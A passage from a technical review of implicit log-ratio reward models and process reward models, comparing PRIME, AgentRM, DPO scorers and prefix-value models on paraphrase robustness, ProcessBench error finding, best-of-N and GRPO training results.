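With $\ell_s$ as the log ratio of token $s$ and $r_o(y)$ as the grade, the advantage that PPO uses for token $t$ is

$$A_t=\sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,s-t}\,(\ell_s-b_\ell)+r_o(y)-b_o$$

The baselines $b_\ell$ and $b_o$ are averages over the other responses to the same prompt. Each token gets the grade of the whole response plus the discounted log ratios from its position onward.

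Cui and colleagues trained a maths model with 7 billion parameters and measured its accuracy on seven maths and coding tests. Average accuracy rose from 28.8% to 36.9% after 240 steps with the grades alone and to 41.0% with PRIME, which reached 43.9% after 592 steps. PRIME needed 40% as many steps as training with the grades alone to reach the same training reward, but each step took about 28% longer. After 240 steps, both methods scored 20.0% on one of the tests, AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. PRIME also improved three other reinforcement learning algorithms by 1.7 to 3.6 points. Compared with VinePPO, which estimates the value of each prefix by sampling continuations, PRIME was slightly more accurate (18.8% against 18.4%) and took 1.2 hours to train instead of 13.9.

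Updating the scorer during policy training seems essential. Cui and colleagues trained another scorer beforehand on 500,000 additional examples and then left it fixed. It was better at first at telling correct from incorrect responses, but got worse as the policy changed, while the updated scorers improved. The choice of reference mattered less, since using the current policy instead of the default, the fixed fine-tuned model, gave similar training rewards. Scoring each batch after the update made the scorer more accurate without raising the policy's training reward, which suggests its accuracy on whole responses was not what limited learning.

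Cui and colleagues describe the log ratios as potential-based shaping, with the prefix sum as the potential, which would explain faster learning with the same best policy. But shaping's guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged doesn't hold here, because the final potential is the response's total score, $r_\theta(y)$, which differs between responses. PRIME therefore rewards the policy both for the grade and for whatever the scorer has learned to favour, which may include formatting. PRIME also sets the divergence penalty to zero, so the policy doesn't optimise the objective that makes the log ratio a soft advantage.

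Given the proposition, the prefix sums might also replace PPO's value model as estimates of the expected result. Cui and colleagues tried this and got an average accuracy of 36.6%, against 35.8% for ordinary PPO. Using the log ratios as rewards in PPO gave 39.4%.

### Fitting the ratio to progress in agent tasks

When an agent shops on a website or moves objects in a simulated house, many test environments report how much of the task it completed as a progress rate between 0 and 1. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained an implicit scorer on 16 attempts per task by minimising the squared difference between the log ratio of each whole attempt and the progress rate of that attempt. They compared it with an explicit reward model that predicts the value of each state. They trained the explicit model on values from a tree search, in which the agent repeatedly tries different actions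 from the same states and averages the results.

Each scorer then chose among five attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent on nine kinds of task, some of which were new to the scorers. The agent's average result was 52.7 without a scorer, 54.7 with the implicit one and 61.5 with the explicit one. On three of the nine kinds of task, the agent did worse with the implicit scorer than without a scorer. One of these was science experiments, where its result fell from 48.5 to 35.4.

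The implicit scorer did better with a fine-tuned agent on the three kinds of task that the scorers had trained on. On household tasks, the agent scored 94.8 with either scorer. In shopping, it scored 61.4 without a scorer, 66.4 with the implicit one and 71.0 with the explicit one. In science, the corresponding scores were 66.6, 70.6 and 76.1.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the log ratio, because the explicit model also learned from much richer data about intermediate states. Still, squared error suits the ratio poorly, because progress rates are never negative, while the average log ratio can't be positive on attempts that the reference model wrote. An offset is harmless when the scorer only chooses among attempts at the same task, but the loss still penalizes it during training.

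For agents that learn during use, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) instead trains the scorer with a DPO-style loss on pairs of attempts, using the previous policy as the reference. It describes PRIME as suitable only for right-or-wrong outcomes. This seems too strict, since PRIME grades code by the share of tests passed and the cross-entropy formula accepts fractions.

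### What newer comparisons show

The 2024 results come from generators that are now old. In tests by Cui and colleagues, a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 82.8% on MATH without a scorer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored lower in 2024, even with an implicit scorer choosing among 64 solutions. Researchers now use the implicit scorer as a baseline for other methods.

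In a test by Gao and colleagues on a small Qwen model, best-of-N accuracy was 25.1% with a DPO scorer, 26.3% with a cross-entropy scorer, and 28.1% with their scorer trained on every prefix.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that adding up step scores gives every step equal credit, whichever step caused the failure. This is true for a single training response, as the "ab" example showed, although overlapping responses can later give the steps different scores. Their scorer has an explicit output that estimates, after each step, the probability that the reasoning so far contains an error. They train it so that a weighted average of these estimates, with more weight on the higher ones, matches the outcome label. They report that it outperforms earlier scorers trained on outcomes, both at finding errors and at choosing solutions. When they used the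 maximum instead of the weighted average, the model soon learned to give a meaningful estimate only after the last step, so a scorer can fit outcome labels well without learning anything about the earlier steps.

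## How wording and formatting move the scores

A reward model that has learned what people value should give similar scores to two responses that mean the same thing. Research suggests that *implicit reward models*, which score a response by its log ratio, often don't do this because their scores depend on the particular words. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons with explicit reward models.

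### Two reward models built from one language model

After reading a text, a language model holds a long list of numbers that summarises it, called the hidden representation. An explicit reward model multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the representation of the prompt and the whole response, $u$ is the list of weights, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The implicit model uses β times the log ratio instead. Both models can use the same language model, preference pairs and loss.

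Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this small difference has large effects. They attribute the effects to how a training step on one pair changes the scores of all other responses.

### How one update changes other scores

Suppose a small training step uses the pair $(x,y_w,y_l)$, and we want to know how it changes the reward of another response $\bar y$ to another prompt $\bar x$. Razin and colleagues assume that the representations stay fixed, so that only the last layer learns. For the explicit model, the change is

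$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\rangle$$

where η is the size of the step and $g=\sigma(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w))$ is larger the worse the model ranks the pair. The new response gains if its representation is more like the winner's than the loser's. Its words matter only through the representation, which tends to encode meaning.

For the implicit model, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the new response (position $k$) and a token in a training response (position $m$):

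$$\Delta r_{\text{IM}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\sum_k\Big[\sum_m\rho_{k,m}(y_w)\langle \bar h_k,h^w_m\rangle-\sum_m\rho_{k,m}(y_l)\langle \bar h_k,h^l_m\rangle\Big]$$

The vectors $\bar h_k$, $h^w_m$ and $h^l_m$ represent the text before each token. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves. For a training response $v$,

$$\rho_{k,m}(v)=\mathbf 1[\bar y_k=v_m]-\pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<m})-\pi_\theta(v_m\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x,v_{<m})$$

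The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two terms subtract the probability of each token in the other's place, and the last measures how much the model's predictions agree in the two places. When the tokens are identical, ρ is positive. It is likely to be negative when the tokens differ but each would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms typically do.

In an invented example, all answers are one word long, and a training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". The new prompt is so similar to the training prompt that the model gives the same probabilities for both, and the dot product of the two context vectors is 1. The explicit model represents each answer by one number, with "Sure" near "Yes" and "Never" near "No". The table leaves out the common factors $\eta g\beta^2$ and $\eta g$.

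| Answer | Probability | ρ with "Yes" | ρ with "No" | Change in implicit reward | Representation | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 | 1 | +2 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| No | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 | −1 | −2 |
| Never | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

The explicit model scores "Sure" as a good answer and "Never" as a bad one. The implicit model has lowered the scores of both by the same amount, because raising the probability of "Yes" lowered the probability of every other word. In longer responses, the effect on a paraphrase depends on many such coefficients, some positive and some negative, so the reward of a paraphrase can fall when the reward of the original rises.

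The likelihood displacement example with "Yes", "No" and "Never" made the opposite simplification. It kept the word vectors fixed and moved the representation, which made words with similar vectors rise or fall together. Real training changes both, so the fixed-representation formula leaves out one way an implicit model can generalise between synonyms. Razin and colleagues say that the extra terms from changing both depend on the architecture and are hard to interpret, and they rely on experiments that train the whole network to show that these terms don't cancel the effect.

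### A theorem about unseen words

Theorem 2 turns the example into a general result. It assumes that:

- the representations stay fixed during training
- every training response is a single token
- both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly
- the developer trains with gradient descent in sufficiently small steps, and the reference model is the starting model.

Both models then fit the training data perfectly. On new pairs whose responses are single tokens never seen as training responses, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 0.5 throughout training, however good the representations are. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the smallest weight vector $u$ that scores each training winner at least 1 above its loser.

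The implicit model fails because training doesn't update the last layer's vector for a token that never appears as a response, so the token's logit is unchanged for every prompt. Its probability still changes because the probabilities must add up to 1, but this shifts the log ratios of all unseen tokens equally. The two responses in a new pair therefore tie, which the paper counts as half correct.

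Real responses share most of their words with some training response, so the theorem describes an extreme case. Razin and colleagues also cite a contrasting result by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

### Agreeing in other words

The simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes" and "My judgement: no", and trained four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement on 80 prompts. They then tested the models on the same answers and on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". They averaged the results over the four models, with three runs each.

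| Answers | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 1 | 1 |
| Original | New | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | New | 1 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 0.02 is far below guessing, so the implicit models had learned a preference that reversed almost completely when the wording changed. The results were similar with β between 0.005 and 0.1, and with higher and lower learning rates.

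The choice of phrases probably contributed to the reversal. Half of the disagreeing training answers begin with "My", and so do both agreeing paraphrases, while both disagreeing paraphrases begin with "I". A model that learned to penalise "My" at the start of an answer would therefore rank the paraphrases the wrong way round. The formula predicts this kind of shared-token effect, but a different set of paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to one half. The experiment shows that an implicit model can fit its training pairs perfectly without learning that agreement distinguishes the two answers in each pair.

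### Paraphrase, translation and a change of subject

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, again with three runs each. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses scored by GPT-4, and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the UltraFeedback test responses with as little overlap in wording as possible, and translated them into French and Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. Further maths and coding pairs came from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

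The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models. Each test set has 200 pairs.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, original wording | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
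| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| Maths | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat, original wording | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Maths | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the implicit models were less accurate on every version of the chat responses but as good or better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes in wording but no less robust to changes of subject.

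The chat results support this conclusion less directly than one would expect. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of both kinds of model by 6 to 7 points, while translation into French lowered the explicit models' scores by about 11 points and the implicit models' by only 3. Rewording therefore hurt the implicit models no more than the explicit ones, but the implicit models already scored about 10 points lower on the original wording. Razin and colleagues attribute this initial gap to the same weakness, because an ordinary test response also expresses familiar content in new words. This is plausible, but other explanations would also fit a gap that exists before any rewording.

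The strongest evidence comes from training on maths. After training on RewardMATH, both explicit and implicit models were about 97% accurate on new pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench maths, the explicit models scored about 99%, while the implicit ones fell almost to chance. The two maths datasets presumably differ in more than their wording, though, and implicit models trained on chat reached 73.7% on the same RewardBench pairs. What the implicit models learned from RewardMATH was specific to the way its solutions were written.

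### Whether implicit models fail because they must generate

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can score correct answers above incorrect ones without learning to write correct answers. Suppose the reference model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts. If training doubles the probability of every correct answer and slightly lowers the probability of the rest, all correct answers score above all incorrect ones, but the model still succeeds only twice in a million attempts. Other researchers had suggested that an implicit model has a harder job than an explicit one, which only has to recognise correct answers, because raising a correct answer's implicit score also raises its probability.

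One test used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but generally hard to find. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, implicit models based on Pythia-1B, a small open model, picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for explicit models. The implicit models produced no valid route for any network in the training or test data.

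Two further experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tested whether other differences between the two kinds of reward model cause the gap. An explicit model that averaged the representations at every response token, instead of using only the last, performed much like the ordinary explicit model, and removing the reference term from an implicit model also made little difference. So neither the use of intermediate tokens nor the division by the reference model seems to cause the gap, and a better choice of reference model is unlikely to make the scores robust to wording.

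### Comparisons on other data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found part of this pattern earlier, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of model on three preference datasets and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The two were about equal on held-out pairs, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 at worst.

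These results differ from those of Razin and colleagues. The implicit models did no worse than explicit models on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data, including when the training pairs were summaries of Reddit posts and the test pairs were summaries of news articles. The studies used different amounts of data and different settings. Lin and colleagues changed the subject between chat, web questions and summaries, while Razin and colleagues changed it from chat to maths and code. Implicit models may therefore have an advantage on only a few new subjects. Both studies found that explicit models do better when the subject stays the same and the responses come from a different source.

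The gap also affects models that learn from the scores. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new pairs for further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B. After the first DPO training, the model had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with explicit labels and 11.1% with implicit ones.

A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), measures how well a scorer adapts to the style a user asks for. Each task has four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality and other features of style. Each response has its own prompt, to which it is the best answer, and is a worse answer to the other three prompts. A scorer that always ranked the four responses in the same order, whatever the prompt, would be right in exactly half of the pairs and would choose the best of the four 25% of the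 time. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family was right in 62.7% of pairs and chose the best response 39.3% of the time. A DPO model with the same backbone was right in 55.4% of pairs and chose the best response 31.1% of the time.

The DPO model's scores depended only slightly on whether the style matched the request. These results can't show whether that came from a fixed style preference or from noise, and the best model of any kind was right in only 70% of pairs. Either way, a score that barely changes with the user's request is a problem for anyone who wants the log ratio to measure quality.

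### What this means for single tokens

These accuracies are all for whole responses, and Razin and colleagues leave rewards for intermediate steps to future work. But their formula applies unchanged to single tokens. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the part of the formula for one value of $k$ gives the change in the score of token $k$. This score rises when training winners contain the same token in a similar context, and tends to fall when they contain a different token that would have fitted there. If two steps of a proof are equally good but one uses "hence" and the other uses "so", the two words can get different scores merely because one appeared more often in the winners.

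The formula also suggests why formatting could strongly affect the scores. The choice between starting a bulleted list and starting a paragraph comes up in answers on every subject, often in similar contexts, whereas a word such as "Canberra" appears in few contexts. If bullets are more common in the preferred answers, updates from thousands of pairs can together raise the score of the token that starts a list. People who used the log ratio as a reward in PPO have reported high scores on punctuation and line breaks.

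A token's position has a similar effect. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) found that, in UltraFeedback responses, tokens near the beginning have much lower average probabilities than later ones, because the model has less context to predict them from. Since no probability can exceed 1, a token with reference probability $p$ can't score higher than $\beta\log(1/p)$. At β = 0.1, the limit is 0.30 for a token with a reference probability of 5%, and 0.005 for one with 95%. Negative scores have no such limit, so a late, predictable token can lose a lot of credit but hardly gain any.

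Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, plotted the token scores for one pair of responses to a question about sorting five numbers. DPO gave nearly the same score to most tokens. It gave lower scores to some wrong ones, such as a "13" in the rejected response, but did not emphasise the words that made one response better than the other.

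Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, averaged the log ratio of each token in the vocabulary over UltraFeedback's validation set. Most tokens had become less likely, and a small share had changed far more than the rest. That share was larger when β was smaller.

The two observations are compatible, because if most scores are close together and a few are extreme, a short response may contain none of the extremes and look uniform. The extreme negative scores that Im and colleagues found are also consistent with this. One plotted pair is weak evidence for a general claim about uniform scores, and the plot shows only one point in training. *Se-DPO* found that the overall ranking of tokens by score size moved steadily towards its final order during a DPO run.

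Jiang and colleagues link the near-uniform scores to DPO adding up token scores without weights, which they say assumes that every token contributes equally to quality. But an unweighted sum can contain very unequal terms, so the near-uniform scores must come from training.

Their own method edits each rejected response into a better one, so that the two differ only in the parts that matter, and gives the changed tokens more weight in the loss. In the plotted pair, it gave higher scores to key words such as "descending order" and penalised the wrong tokens more clearly. The token scores looked quite different in the plot, but accuracy on whole responses hardly changed. On held-out pairs, the method's implicit reward ranked the preferred response higher 73.6% of the time, against 72.2% for DPO, and the average gap between the two responses' rewards rose from 0.54 to 0.74.

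Liu and colleagues trained Tulu 2 models with different values of β. The model trained with β = 0.02 had the best results on AlpacaEval, and its implicit reward ranked 76.6% of validation pairs correctly. With β = 0.005 the model's output degenerated, yet its implicit reward still ranked 75.0% correctly. Ranking accuracy was almost the same for the good model and the broken one, so high accuracy on whole responses doesn't show that the scores of single tokens are reliable.

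The explicit models' advantage may not carry over to individual tokens either. An explicit head can be applied after every token to get differences in score, but a head trained only on complete responses has not been trained to score unfinished ones. Comparing the two kinds of scorer at this level requires text with labelled errors, such as the maths solutions in the ProcessBench benchmark. An easier check, which needs no labels, is to paraphrase a few steps, change bullets to prose, and see whether the scores of those steps change by less than the gap between a correct step and a wrong one.

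## Testing whether the scores find errors

A per-token score can find mistakes only if it is low on the wrong parts of a response and not on the rest. The best-known evidence that a DPO model's log ratios do this is a figure in *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, that colours the words of a summary by their scores. Later work tested such scores on thousands of reasoning steps, and the results for small models were much worse.

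### The job-offer summary

Rafailov and colleagues introduced two errors into a correct summary of a Reddit post. The poster had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview, received an offer of $38,000 and wondered whether to negotiate. In the altered summary, the offer became "250k" and the "entry level position" became a "management position". The researchers then computed the log ratio of every token in both versions, using Pythia 2.8B after DPO and, as the reference, the fine-tuned model that DPO started from.

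They report that the two errors stood out while the other tokens kept similar scores. The second error stood out even though it came after the first, which they take as a sign that the model can combine what it learned from different training examples. In two more pairs, "busted knee" stood out in a summary of a post about running, and "iPhone" stood out in one about cameras. The model ranked the correct summary above the edited one in all three pairs.

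The model had learned only from judgements of whole summaries, so this is an interesting result. Rafailov and colleagues call it qualitative and ask for a larger study. The main difficulty is that an inserted word that contradicts the post is also a word the reference model didn't expect. One might think that dividing by the reference probability removes this effect, but it doesn't. Suppose training changes the logit of each possible next token $a$ by $\delta_a$. Leaving out the factor β, the score is then

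$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=\delta_a-\log\sum_b\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid s)\,e^{\delta_b}$$

The likely tokens dominate the sum on the right. If the reference model is almost certain of a token, the two terms nearly cancel and the score is close to zero, whatever training did to that token. The terms need not cancel for an unlikely token, so its score can be large in either direction. Even random changes to the logits would therefore make unexpected words stand out.

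The scores could also have the right sign when training has taught the model nothing about salaries or about this post. Suppose the reference model gives "38" a probability of 0.9 as the start of the offer, "45" a probability of 0.099 and "250" a probability of 0.001. Suppose training only makes the model more confident, by raising each probability to the power 1.2 and rescaling. At β = 0.1, the scores of the three tokens are 0.004, −0.040 and −0.132, so "250" still scores much lower than the other two.

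The example shows that training on whole summaries can produce scores that differ sharply between tokens, and that errors of this kind can be among the tokens that stand out. Each edit was both wrong and surprising, so the example can't show which of the two the scores respond to. Changing the offer to "45k" would have been a harder test, since that number appears in the post and a careless summary could easily include it. We also can't estimate from three hand-made examples how often the scores miss an error or flag a correct word.

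### A wrong token with a high score

Liu and colleagues found an exceptionally high score on one of the wrong tokens in a broken database query from their text-to-SQL experiments, which is evidence against the scores finding errors. They nevertheless cite the job-offer result to support the claim that DPO can direct reward to key tokens.

The important difference may be who wrote the error. Rafailov and colleagues put "250k" into the summary themselves, whereas the DPO model wrote the faulty query. Suppose software always picks the most likely next token, and the trained model picks $a$ where the reference model would have picked $b$. Then $\pi(a)\ge\pi(b)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\le\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)$, which means

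$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\;\ge\;\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

The token $a$ that the trained model chose always scores at least as high as the token $b$ that it replaced, even if $b$ was right and $a$ is a new mistake. Low scores can still reveal errors that another writer made, or that the reference model would also have made. But a DPO model's log ratios are poorly suited to finding the mistakes that DPO introduced, which a developer checking the model's own output will probably care about most.

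### What ProcessBench measures

ProcessBench is a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning. It contains solutions by various language models to problems from four datasets, listed here from easiest to hardest: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Each solution has a label that gives its first wrong step or marks it as having none. The task is to find only the first error because it is often unclear whether a step after an error counts as correct.

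A scorer has to name the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. The benchmark measures its accuracy on the solutions with an error and its accuracy on those without one, then combines the two into an F1 score, which here is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_{\text{error}}\,a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{error}}+a_{\text{correct}}}$$

A scorer that finds the first error in 20% of the faulty solutions and marks 80% of the correct ones as correct has an F1 of 32, although the average of the two rates is 50. A scorer that marks every solution as correct has an F1 of 0. A solution with eight steps has nine possible answers (one for each step, plus "no error"), so random guessing would give an F1 of about 11.

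To use log ratios for this, researchers add up β times the log ratios of the tokens in a step, apply the logistic function and treat the result as the probability that the step is correct. With a cut-off of one half, a step counts as wrong when its sum is below zero. The position of zero matters here because neither the trained model nor the reference model wrote the solutions. For tokens that a third model $q$ writes, the average score in each state is

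$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]=\beta D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The log-probability ratio is positive when the trained model predicts the writer's text better than the reference model does, and negative when it predicts the text worse. A scorer can therefore mark many steps of a solution as wrong just because training moved the model away from that writer's style.

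### Finding errors and ranking solutions

Gao and colleagues tested five scorers on ProcessBench and on best-of-N selection:

- a DPO scorer
- an implicit process reward model trained with cross-entropy
- Q-RM, an explicit scorer of tokens
- EndoRM, which takes token rewards from the fine-tuned model itself
- their own prefix-value model, which also uses the log ratio but learns from every prefix.

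The table shows results for two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The F1 scores are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench, and the best-of-N figures are average accuracies in percent on two maths tests with N set to 4, 16 and 64.

| Scorer | F1, 0.6B | F1, 8B | Best-of-N, 0.6B | Best-of-N, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 26.3 | 46.7 |
| Implicit process reward model | 25.4 | 42.2 | 25.1 | 46.7 |
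| EndoRM | 30.6 | 30.8 | 21.2 | 40.5 |
| Q-RM (explicit) | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.1 | 47.3 |
| Prefix-value model | 39.1 | 45.6 | 28.1 | 46.8 |

(The paper's introduction swaps the small model's best-of-N results for the first two scorers. The results on the individual tests average to 26.3 for DPO and 25.1 for the implicit model, as in the table.)

On the small model, the DPO scorer is 11 points behind the prefix-value model at finding errors, but only 2 points behind at choosing solutions. EndoRM is the worst at choosing solutions but finds errors better than the DPO scorer. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the DPO scorer is within about 3 points of the best F1. It is the best of the five on the MATH part, with 48.2 against 47.8 for the prefix-value model and 45.2 for Q-RM. A larger model seems to divide the credit for a whole solution among its steps much better than a small one.

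The results for Llama 3.2 models are similar. With 1 billion parameters, the prefix-value model reached an F1 of 34.0, while the other four scorers were between 27.3 and 30.2. With 3 billion parameters, it reached 38.3, compared with 37.7 for Q-RM and 31.9 for the DPO scorer.

Best-of-N is a poor test of whether a scorer finds errors, because almost any reasonable scorer gets about the same result. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used each of ten scorers to choose among eight solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. All ten, including a DPO scorer and an implicit cross-entropy scorer, had an average accuracy between 60.0% and 60.8% on three tests. A perfect scorer would have reached 69.1%. The differences among the ten are too small to show which scorer a developer should trust on single steps.

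### Scoring a step or the whole prefix

Yuan and colleagues had used the sum over the whole prefix to judge a step. Gao and colleagues compared this with the sum over the step alone. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the F1 scores were:

| Scorer | Sum over the prefix | Sum over the step |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Implicit process reward model | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Prefix-value model | 32.1 | 39.1 |

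The step sum finds errors better for all three models, and the gain is largest for the prefix-value model. This fits poorly with the paper's argument. Gao and colleagues describe that model's training target as matching its use, but its loss trains prefix scores and constrains step sums only indirectly.

### Trained on totals and used on parts

Gao and colleagues attribute the weak results of the DPO scorer and the implicit model to a mismatch between training and use. Training determines only the total score of a complete response, but users use the scores of its parts, and those scores may reflect formatting instead of the quality of a step.

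The format of the text did change between training and test. Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on solutions that mark each step with a label such as ASSESS, ADVANCE or VERIFY. They used solutions from these fine-tuned models both to train the reward models and for best-of-N. The ProcessBench solutions are in a different format.

This makes the diagnosis plausible but doesn't prove it, because ProcessBench differs from best-of-N in two ways: its format is unfamiliar, and the task is to locate an error rather than rank whole solutions. Either difference could explain the DPO scorer's low F1. Marking the first error in some of the fine-tuned models' own solutions would separate the two explanations, because the format would be familiar and only the task would be new.

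The prefix-value model keeps the log ratio but changes what it has to predict. With $\bar v_t=S_t/t$ as the mean score of the first $t$ tokens and $l$ as the label of the final answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the loss for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,l\log\sigma(\bar v_t-m)+(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t+m)\big)\Big]$$

The new loss trains the model to score every prefix of a correct response above the margin $m$ and every prefix of an incorrect one below $-m$. This rules out some of the models that fit whole responses equally well. In the example with "aa" and "bb", one of those models gave the first token no credit, so the prefixes "a" and "b" both score zero, which the loss penalises.

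On average, the labels estimate the chance of success from each prefix, even though a correct first step is labelled "wrong" whenever the response fails later. Gao and colleagues add a margin and train on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so they don't claim that the trained scores are true probabilities. Most long prefixes occur only once in the data, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

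The loss doesn't remove the reference model's limit on positive scores. The mean score of a prefix can be at most β times the average *surprisal* of its tokens, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's reference probability. Gao and colleagues use β = 10 and $m$ = 5, so a prefix can reach the margin only if its average surprisal is at least 0.5, which corresponds to a geometric mean reference probability of at most 61%. A correct solution in more predictable words can't reach the margin, but wrong solutions face no such limit. The margin still helps, since setting it to zero lowered the F1 on the small model from 39.1 to 37.0.

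Gao and colleagues also tried giving more weight to early or late prefixes in the loss. Weighting early prefixes raised the F1 on the small model to 40.1 but lowered best-of-N accuracy on MATH from 45.2% to 43.1%. Weighting late prefixes lowered the F1 to 37.2 and raised the accuracy to 46.5%. A developer would therefore train a scorer somewhat differently for finding errors than for choosing among finished solutions.

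In another experiment, Gao and colleagues tested whether the score of a single token predicts the outcome. They cut solutions at random points, took the five most likely next tokens at each point and let the model finish the solution once from each. Over 2,500 such continuations, the correlation between a token's score and the final result was 0.02. The test could hardly have produced a high correlation. The fine-tuned model solves about a third of these problems, so the results have a standard deviation of about 0.47. If the choice of token typically changed the chance of success by 2 percentage points, even a perfect score would have a correlation of only 0.02/0.47, or about 0.04. The standard error of the measured correlation is about 0.02.

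### Effect on reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues then used the scorers to train models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and gives every token in a response that response's grade relative to the group. They added to this grade an advantage for each token, computed from the scorer. The table shows the average accuracy in percent on five maths tests, with eight samples per problem.

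| Training | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| GRPO with grades alone | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| GRPO with the DPO scorer | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with the prefix-value model | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| The same, with extra candidate tokens | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

Adding the DPO scorer lowered accuracy on the smaller Qwen model and the larger Llama model, and raised it on the other two. Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the difference between 14.0 and 14.5 could be chance, as could the 0.8-point gain on the 8-billion-parameter model. These results show no dependable benefit from the DPO scorer over grading the final answer alone. The prefix-value model did better than the grades alone on all four models, by 1.8 and 2.8 points on the Qwen models and by half a point or less on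 the Llama models.

The last row adds what Gao and colleagues call distribution-level reinforcement learning. The update also uses the log ratios of tokens that the model didn't write but gave a probability of at least 10%. On average, 1.33 tokens per position meet this threshold, so there is often no extra token to add, and the gains are small. With the DPO scorer, the extra tokens raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 14.0% to 14.1%.

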